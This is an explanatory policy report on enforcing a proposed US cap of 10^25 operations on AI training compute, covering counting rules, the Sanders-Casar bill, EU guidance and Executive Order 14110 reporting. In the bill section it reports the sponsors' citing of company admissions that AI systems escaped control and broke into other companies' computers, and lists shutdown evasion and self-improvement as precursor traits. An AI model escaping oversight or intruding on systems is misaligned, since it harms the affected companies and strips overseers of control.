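# Enforcing a national cap on AI training compute through reporting and attestation

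## What a training-compute cap is and what its enforcer must know

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Exceeding it is an offence. No country appears to have enacted a cap, but a bill that reached the US Congress in September 2026 would impose a temporary one at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Enforcing a cap domestically is mostly a problem of information. The government has to find out which companies can train models at that scale, how much computing each model took, and whether it can believe what the companies tell it.

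### Training and the unit that measures it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. Training adjusts them. A computer feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this across trillions of words. Developers usually follow this long first stage with shorter ones, such as fine-tuning, which applies much the same procedure to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to change how the model behaves.

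Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition a chip performs is an operation, or FLOP. FLOP stands for floating-point operation, after the number format that AI chips mostly use, which stores a number as digits and a scale, as in scientific notation. A model's training compute is the total number of operations that go into it, though a counting rule still has to specify whether that total includes, for example, failed attempts or later fine-tuning.

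Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, has a theoretical peak rate of about 10^15 operations a second. In practice a chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and the share of the peak it achieves is called its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would need nearly 800 years to do 10^25 operations, and about 3,200 would need three months. To train one model together, the chips would also have to exchange partial results continually over a fast network. A group of chips connected this way is called a cluster.

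Legislators who want to limit AI care about what models can do, and they use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a stand-in. Capability is hard to write into a limit because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer does know roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it, since that figure determines how many chips to buy or rent. The chips are expensive, they come from a handful of suppliers, and thousands of them in one place draw enough power to be hard to hide. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows.

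Training compute is only loosely linked to capability, however. Training methods improve, so the same number of operations yields a better model each year. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each question. A fixed cap therefore limits capability less over time, and anyone who proposes one needs a way to revise it.

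### Caps and reporting thresholds

A reporting threshold is an amount of compute above which a developer or chip owner must report to the government but may still proceed. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission and take steps to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same figure for reports to the federal government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

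A cap demands more of its enforcer than a reporting threshold set at the same amount of compute. A company that hides a run from a reporting regime avoids some paperwork and scrutiny, but one that hides a run from a cap keeps a model that may be worth billions of dollars. The reward for a false report is therefore far larger under a cap, and the government has much more reason to check. A report filed a month after training ends can still serve the purpose of a reporting threshold, whereas the enforcer of a cap wants to know before the run crosses the limit, while it can still be stopped. Small counting errors also matter more under a cap. A developer that unknowingly exceeds a reporting threshold by 10% has to file a late form, but exceeding a cap by the same amount may be a crime.

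Reporting thresholds are the natural place to look for enforcement tools, because they are the only compute rules that governments have tried to run.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The only current American proposal for a cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Press accounts differ on some of its terms.

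The bill combines two prohibitions. The permanent one would outlaw artificial superintelligence. In a release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors define this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The Hong Kong news site HK01 adds, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, that the ban extends to systems with "precursor" traits, such as evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or improving themselves recursively. These definitions concern capability rather than compute, and an inspector could apply them only by testing models.

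The cap is part of the temporary pause on "advanced" AI. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one that took at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations to train. Counting integer operations closes a small gap, since chips can do some of the arithmetic in whole-number formats. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the threshold as "more than" 10^25, but the difference is unlikely to affect any real training run.

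The sources differ more over who controls the figure. The Standard reports that the statute fixes the starting figure and the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence adjusts it every year. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, writes that the secretary would have total authority to define advanced AI. Both can be right if nothing limits the yearly adjustment. A secretary might lower the figure as better methods get more out of each operation, or raise it to spare ordinary models as chips become cheaper. A developer would need to know which year's figure governs a run that starts in November and ends in February.

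During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and developers could not deploy systems they had not already released. Fine-tuning a model can take a tiny fraction of the operations used to train it, on a few dozen chips or fewer, so an enforcer who watched only for enormous runs would miss it. The enforcer would have to know which model somebody was working on and whether its original training had used more than 10^25 operations.

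The Standard reports that the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. The cap would therefore be in force while its enforcer was still hiring. Prosecutors could bring cases in the meantime, but without most of the technical staff the bill envisages. After the pause, the compute limit would become more like a licensing threshold. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a system in which companies need government authorisation to develop qualifying models and separate approval to deploy them.

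The department would have strong powers on paper. Wilkins reports that AI companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or rendered inoperative. This access would settle many disputes about training runs the department already knew of, but it would help less with a data centre nobody had told it about.

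Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide. HK01 reports a ten-year ban from the industry for employees who are not decision-makers. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and threatens companies with a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this is a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Because the prison terms depend on recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show both that the total exceeded 10^25 and that a particular person disregarded the risk of crossing that line. Evidence of that disregard would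 most likely come from the company's own reports and internal records.

The sponsors' case rests mainly on the incidents of the summer of 2026. In its release of 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and broken into other companies' computers, and noted that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its breach. It also noted that all three companies had promised in writing to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and argued that a statute would hold them to that promise. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that on a press call Casar stressed recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Some current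 employees of the leading laboratories agree with the sponsors, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke for himself, both quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

These incidents are a reason to want somebody other than the developers in charge of the safeguards, but a weaker reason to draw the line at 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at around 2 × 10^25, and the systems that alarmed the sponsors came more than three years later and almost certainly used far more compute. A low line can be defended as a margin against improving methods, but neither the one-page summary nor the 3 September release contains a compute figure.

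Opponents mostly argue from competition. The Standard reports critics' warnings that slowing American development could weaken the country's competitiveness, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though Common Dreams noted that he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general. The sponsors respond that the United States should seek international agreements and use export controls to stop such systems from being built anywhere. If other governments did not cooperate, a domestic cap would bind American developers but not foreign ones, and would give American developers a reason to train abroad. People might accept those drawbacks if they think the next generation of models is likely to be catastrophic, but not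 if they think the danger is remote.

The bill's prospects improved in November 2026 but were still not good. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original House sponsors, called for the pause to top the party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. The House and Senate bills remained in committee. They lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and Trump, who could veto the result, stays in office until 2029. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models (the most advanced ones) but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. It also lists several rival proposals.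 One, the FRONTIER Act of Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and would rely on incident reports, independent audits and an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's development.

### What the enforcer has to find out

If a cap of 10^25 operations became law, the officials enforcing it would need to know who has the means to train above it, how much compute each run used, whether the reports they receive are true, and whether any runs went unreported.

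Developers outside the few famous laboratories may also be able to train above the cap. A training run that takes 3,200 H100s three months would take 800 of them a year, which a patient developer could accept. Developers can also rent chips from a cloud provider, a company that sells access to computing power, which American rules call infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A register of chip owners would therefore miss many of the people who could break the cap. To reach them, a government can require providers to carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer is doing, before or while serving them.

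The developer knows the most about the size of each run. Its engineers know how many chips they used, for how long and at what utilisation, and they can include this in a self-report, which is a developer's or owner's own statement to the government. A cloud provider knows how many chips and hours it billed for, but it may not know whether its customer was training a model or serving an existing one to the public.

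Attestation helps an enforcer check whether a report is true, but the word has two meanings. A legal attestation is a statement, signed by a company officer or an outside auditor, that a report is true, with liability if it is false. A hardware attestation is a record of what ran on a chip. The chip, or a device attached to it, makes the record and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from that device and has not been altered since.

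A legal attestation can cover facts that no chip could record, such as whether two runs in different cities belonged to the same project, but its reliability depends on the signer's honesty or fear of punishment. A hardware attestation does not depend on the honesty of whoever files the report, but it covers only chips that produce attestation records. Someone also has to work out from those records whether the chip was training a model and how many operations the training took.

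Both kinds of attestation depend on a report. If nobody declares a run, there is no statement to sign and no figure to compare with a chip's records, so finding the run takes a different method. Suppose a company with 20,000 H100s truthfully declares one run of 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the cap. At 40% utilisation, that run occupied the cluster for about nine days. At the same rate, the cluster could do 10^25 operations in a little over two weeks and roughly 25 times as many in a year. An inspector who has confirmed every detail of the declared run therefore still knows almost nothing about what the chips did for the other 356 days.

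In compute accounting, an inspector tries to match all the chip-hours a data centre had available to the workloads its owner declares, until too few remain unexplained to hide a large training run. Even a perfect account of one data centre can miss compute structuring, in which a developer splits a training run among several providers or accounts so that each part stays below the reporting threshold.

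## Counting the compute used in a training run

Developers can calculate training compute from the chips, by multiplying how fast they ran by how long they ran, or from the model, by multiplying the operations in one training step by the number of steps. Both calculations are simple. Deciding which activities to count is harder, and it can change the total by more than any measurement error.

### The hardware count and the architecture count

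The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for companies that fall under the AI Act. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 35% of that peak. The cluster does 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches 10^25 operations after about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days. If the developer adds or removes chips partway through, it calculates the operations for each period and adds the results.

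Utilisation is the input an outsider is least likely to know. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of peak. The example run needs 58 days to reach 10^25 at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%. An inspector who knew only that 10,000 H100s had run for 33 days could put the total anywhere from 5.7 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25, a range that includes the cap.

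A chip's peak rate depends on the number format. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the operations they can do per second but makes each operation less precise. The figure of 10^15 for an H100 is its 16-bit rate. If the developer had trained in 8 bits at the same utilisation, the cluster would have reached 10^25 operations in under 17 days, and an inspector who wrongly assumed 16 bits would have recorded half the true total. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues do the same, arguing that two models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in either format.

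That principle is harder to maintain for experimental models that replace most multiplications with one-bit arithmetic, which uses much less energy. Erben and colleagues suggest dividing the count for such a model by about 38, but they derive that factor from the energy saved per operation, and an operation that uses less energy is still one operation. Their suggestion would let a developer do about 38 times as much training under the same cap. The Sanders-Casar bill counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so the discount would probably not be allowed under it.

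The architecture method starts from the text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step the chips run a batch of tokens through the model (the forward pass) and then work backwards to find how each weight should change (the backward pass). In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which brings the total to six operations per weight per token:

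training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13, or 10^25 operations. If each step handles 16 million tokens, a step takes about 9.6 × 10^18 operations and the run takes a little over a million steps. The cluster in the hardware example would complete one step every 2.7 seconds and again finish in 33 days.

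The formula leaves out some work that requires more compute as passages get longer, but this makes little difference at present. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which only some of the weights work on any given token, so the formula should count only the active weights. Using the total weights would overstate the compute. A developer could also hide compute by understating the active share, which few outsiders could check.

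A developer can do the architecture count before training starts, because it needs only the plan, while a forecast from hardware has to guess the utilisation. After training, the hardware count is easier to use, works for almost any training technique, and does not require the developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware count for these reasons, but want developers to report both.

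The study compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It proposes that the regulator use the mean of the two estimates, but its main text specifies the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean. Under a cap of 10^25, a developer with estimates of 1.19 × 10^25 and 0.85 × 10^25 would be just over the limit by the geometric mean and just under it by the harmonic mean.

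Agreement between the architecture count and the hardware count is weaker evidence than it appears. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by measuring how many tokens the cluster processes each second, converting that into operations with the architecture formula, and dividing by the peak rate. A developer who puts this utilisation into the hardware formula is repeating the architecture count. The two counts are independent only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as the chips' activity logs, so an inspector who compares them to verify a declared total needs to know how utilisation was measured.

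### Which operations belong in the total

The European Commission's guidelines set a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Erben and colleagues use a narrower rule, counting an operation only if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it produces training material that depends on the current state of that model and would be of little use for training another model.

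Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, start from the expectation that companies will game whatever standard they face. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the money and compute that the developer spends on developing a model, including work that did not feed directly into the final version.
2. Leave out open models and datasets that the developer obtains free from others.
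3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, provided that it does not also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that passing either one triggers the rule.
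7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

The sixth principle responds to one way of avoiding part of a compute limit. Text written by a model is cheaper than text written by people but takes a lot of compute to generate, so a developer limited only in compute can pay people to write training text instead, which uses none.

The three sets of rules agree about the core of a training run and disagree about almost everything around it.

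| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A model's own attempts during reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Synthetic data from another model | Counts unless the data is public | Does not count if others could reuse the data | Counts unless free from others |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Does not count | Counts unless the teacher is free from others |
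| Abandoned runs and experiments | Do not count if they yielded only lessons for staff | Do not count | Count |
| Fine-tuning purely for safety | Counts | Counts | Does not count |

Pre-training, the long first stage on general text, usually makes up most of the total. There is little to dispute in counting it, apart from whether to include repeated calculations. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work, which seems harmless because repeating a calculation does not improve the model.

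Counting only weight updates could understate the compute most in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Generating the attempts can take most of the compute. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only weight updates would have left out more than 99% of the compute.

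Language models are a less extreme case. Erben and colleagues put the later training stages of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 20% of its compute, and most other developers publish nothing comparable. All three sets of rules count the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. If a cap left them out, developers would shift compute from pre-training into reinforcement learning. Even when the rules include these attempts, a hardware count can be too low, because generating them does not need one tightly connected cluster. A developer could spread the work over the servers that normally answer customers' questions and report only the chips in the training cluster.

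Synthetic data is text that another model writes for use in training. Generating it takes only the forward pass, or about two operations per active weight per token. Suppose that 2 trillion of the 16.7 trillion tokens in the earlier example are synthetic, and that the developer selected them as the best tenth of 20 trillion tokens generated by a model of the same size. Generating all 20 trillion took 4 × 10^24 operations. The run totals 1.4 × 10^25 operations under the Commission's rule, which includes discarded samples, but stays at 10^25 under Erben and colleagues' rule.

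They defend the exclusion by arguing that a regulator can seldom tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or from which model, and that a company that generates its own data should not fare worse than one that buys it. They concede that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's exemption for public data has a similar justification, but a developer could avoid counting the compute used to generate a dataset by publishing it shortly before training on it. Casper and colleagues would close this loophole by counting anything the same developer released openly in, say, the previous six months.

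Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If a developer trains a teacher with 4 × 10^25 operations and then a student with 8 × 10^24, the student's total is 8 × 10^24 under the Commission's rule and 4.8 × 10^25 if the teacher's training counts. Erben and colleagues would add only the compute the teacher uses to produce answers for the student, which is usually small by comparison. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million did not include the training of R1, the model it learned from. But DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's own base model, so a rule would need a way to assign training compute between the two models.

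A cap would make new teacher models above 10^25 FLOP illegal, so whether a teacher's compute counts toward its student's total matters mainly for teachers that already exist or are trained abroad. If it did not count, a developer could keep producing compliant students of a teacher above the cap indefinitely. If it did count, small models trained on GPT-4's outputs would become illegal, and a developer who had bought those outputs might not know the teacher's total. The second principle of Casper and colleagues exempts free open models because anybody can already use them. This does not solve the problem, because it would exempt Llama 3.1 405B, which is free to download and took almost four times the cap to train.

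Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute goes into abandoned runs and experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the leading companies as "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipe. Erben and colleagues leave this compute out of the count because they regard such work as a contribution to general knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, takes a similar position. Casper and colleagues object that developers often train several versions and keep the best. Five runs of 9 × 10^24 would each fall under the cap, even though the project used 4.5 × 10^25 in total.

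For a reporting rule, Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument, since the regulator loses little by hearing about too many projects. For a cap, I would use the narrower count. The best of five runs is somewhat better than an average one, but far less capable than a single run five times as large. Counting every experiment would also force a company to divide the compute used for shared research among its models, which would give it a way to cheat. The narrower count still has to include any run whose weights end up in the final model. Otherwise, a developer could stop at 9 × 10^24 operations, declare the run a failed experiment, and resume from its last saved copy.

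A developer can also combine the weights of several models into one. Suppose it trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each and combines them into a mixture of experts. The Commission would add up the compute used to train all ten, giving 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 9 × 10^24, because combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way and that regulators might have to reconsider. A cap would give developers a strong enough incentive to do so to justify starting with the Commission's rule.

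Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work so that a limit does not discourage it, and would make developers justify each exemption in the itemised report. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Another question, which matters for California's law, is how much compute a company inherits when it fine-tunes someone else's model.

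### How much error the rules accept

Casper and colleagues leave the size of the error margin to regulators and standards bodies. The Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the reported one. It also expects the provider to document its assumptions. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. To be confident of staying under a cap of 10^25 with that margin, a developer would have to keep its estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24.

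Erben and colleagues let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. If the untracked part is also left out of the count, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 could be recorded as about 9.6 × 10^24. They consider such errors tolerable because compute thresholds work on a scale of tenfold differences. Under a cap of 10^25, though, a prosecutor could not rely on a count with a 30% margin of error to prove a violation unless the run was well over the limit. A workable cap would need rules on whether the limit applies to the estimate or the true figure, and on which side bears the uncertainty.

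### What outsiders can estimate

An outsider without a developer's records has to estimate the inputs. Epoch AI has the largest public collection of such estimates, which its *AI scaling* put at over 3,700 models in November 2026. Epoch AI takes training compute from publications where it can, and otherwise estimates it from the model's design and data or from the hardware and training time. According to its *Data on AI Models*, it labels an estimate "Confident" if it is accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes these ranges as 90% confidence intervals.

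Even estimates with the best label, "Confident", are too imprecise for enforcing a cap. If the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, had that label, its range would be about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25. A "Likely" estimate would have to exceed 10^26 for its whole range to lie above a limit of 10^25.

The newest models are the hardest to estimate. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. On that trend, some 2026 models should have passed Grok 4 by a wide margin. But growth may have slowed. Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Nobody outside the companies can say whether newer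 models have passed Grok 4 or growth has slowed, because the developers of the leading closed models do not publish their totals.

Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold have the same gap. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Those counts include only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

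In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing compute estimates for whole companies. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the compute that five large developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cautions that the compute a developer uses differs from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs. A regulator can use company totals to identify who has the means to exceed a cap, but not to determine whether a company put its chips into one run of 10^26 or a hundred experiments of 10^24.

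### Whether 10^25 keeps its meaning

The faster training methods improve, the faster a fixed cap becomes less effective at limiting capability. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023 by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about four times a year.

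Grok 4 used about 50 times the proposed cap. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer who stayed at 10^25 FLOP could match a run of that size, done with mid-2025 methods, by about spring 2029. With a halving time of five months it would take until late 2027, and with fourteen months until early 2032. The cap would therefore delay that level of performance by between two and seven years, and the estimate of the halving time is too imprecise to narrow the range.

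The evidence for these dates has obvious weaknesses. The study measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to the abilities that worry legislators, and its data end before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Erben and colleagues add that testing efficiency gains at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. More compute also does not reliably produce a better model. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

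A cap could itself change how quickly training becomes more efficient. Companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models. If they could not build larger ones, they would have more reason to put their best researchers and spare chips into doing more with 10^25 operations, and a rule that didn't count experiments would let them. But some methods only prove useful at scales the cap would forbid, so progress might slow.

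One remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. To hold capability constant for three years at the central estimate, a regulator would have to cut it from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^23. The cut would be to 7 × 10^22 at the fast end of the interval and 1.7 × 10^24 at the slow end, a 25-fold difference. The fast-end threshold is below the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so it would put ordinary commercial models under the ban.

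Erben and colleagues recommend the opposite for the EU, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They want it to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and a fixed threshold catches too many as the frontier advances. Missing a small but dangerous model is acceptable in their scheme because the AI Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. A cap meant to prevent certain capabilities from existing has to move down instead, and the only comparable backstop in the Sanders-Casar bill is its ban on superintelligence.

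Lowering the figure would also bring more existing models under that bill's ban on fine-tuning, including open models that thousands of people have already downloaded.

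## Reports on training runs and clusters under Executive Order 14110

From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States had the kind of reporting requirement that a cap would depend on. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about very large training runs, and owners of very large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also administers export controls, collected one round of responses and drafted a permanent reporting system but never adopted it.

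### Who had to report, and what

Executive Order 14110, which the White House issued on 30 October 2023, covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, attacking software automatically or evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

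These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do harmful things, and what the company had done in response.

Under a separate requirement, any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Another provision dealt with foreign customers of American cloud providers.

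The enforcer of a cap would mostly want the training plans and the cluster locations. A record of who holds which weights would also help enforce a ban on fine-tuning like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, since nobody can fine-tune a model without access to its weights. The test results would reveal little about compute.

The order set interim thresholds and required the Commerce Department to update them regularly. BIS proposed its own thresholds in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024.

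| | Order's interim threshold | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters | Peak of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 Gbit/s | Peak above 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 300 Gbit/s, on any number of sites |

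BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Grok-3, the first known model above that figure, came out a month after the order was revoked, so the model threshold mainly applied to planned training runs while the order was in force.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, because models trained on DNA or protein sequences are much smaller than language models and might help someone design a pathogen. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would reach that threshold, 10^23 operations, in about three days. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations. That is ten times the biological threshold but a tenth of the proposed cap of 10^25, so a single cap at that level would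 not restrict models of ESM3's size.

The order counted a model once its total compute passed 10^26 operations, but the BIS proposal applied the threshold to each training run. Under the BIS wording, a developer could argue that it had done a pre-training run of 9 × 10^25 and a separate reinforcement-learning run of 2 × 10^25, neither of which it had to report. BIS defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but it did not say when two stages make one run. A cap would need to count a model's total compute, as the order did. BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition is two operations, so that developers could not halve their totals by counting each pair as one.

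The cluster threshold had a similar gap. BIS excluded sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero that doubles a chip's advertised speed, but did not specify a number format. xAI announced 100,000 H100s when it opened its Colossus data centre in September 2024. An H100's 16-bit rate is about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second, so Colossus was about 1% below the threshold at that rate and at almost double the threshold at the 8-bit rate.

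Dropping the single-site condition improved the rule, since developers had begun to link neighbouring data centres to train one model. Raising the network speed threshold weakened it, because an owner could have kept a cluster of any size off the register by dividing it into parts below 10^20 operations a second and joining them with links slower than 300 billion bits a second (Gbit/s). Slower links make it harder to train one model across many chips, but not impossible.

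### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

The order did not say how often companies should report. Under the BIS proposal in the Federal Register, they would have emailed a notice every quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notice would have covered large runs and new clusters planned for the next six months, so an April notice would have included plans up to 15 October. The accompanying explanation also mentions activities during the quarter just ended.

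The notice could be brief. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct any notice or answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days, with a possible extension, to answer requests for clarification. The questions would have to cover the order's topics for developers and "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks, and BIS could add more.

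This list omitted clusters, although the order required owners to report their location and capacity. It also omitted the number of operations in a run. BIS could have asked about both, but the text did not require it to, and a company could have met the notice requirement by reporting a run "above 10^26" without giving a figure. Enforcing a cap requires the figure, the counting method and the estimated error.

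The system worked best for companies that planned early and stuck to their plans. A developer who decided in March to start a run in September would have reported it on 15 April, five months ahead. But a developer with 100,000 H100s might have had nothing planned on 15 April and begun a run of 10^26 operations on 20 April. At 40% utilisation, the run would have ended around 19 May. BIS would have learned of it on 15 July and received detailed answers in mid-August at the earliest, three months after the model was finished.

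After a company's first report, BIS would have required a notice each quarter, even with nothing new to report. After seven such quarters, the company could stop until it had another large run or cluster. That seems reasonable for a developer who has stopped training, but it makes for a poor register of clusters. Read literally, the rule required companies to report acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, but not continuing to own one. An owner who bought one cluster and no more could have stopped reporting after 21 months while the chips were still running.

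The reporting duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to anyone located in the United States, and to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. A subsidiary incorporated in another country is legally separate from its parent, unlike a branch, so an American company might have been able to train models through such a subsidiary without reporting. The proposal did not address this gap, which is modest in a reporting rule but would offer an obvious way to evade a cap.

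### The Defense Production Act

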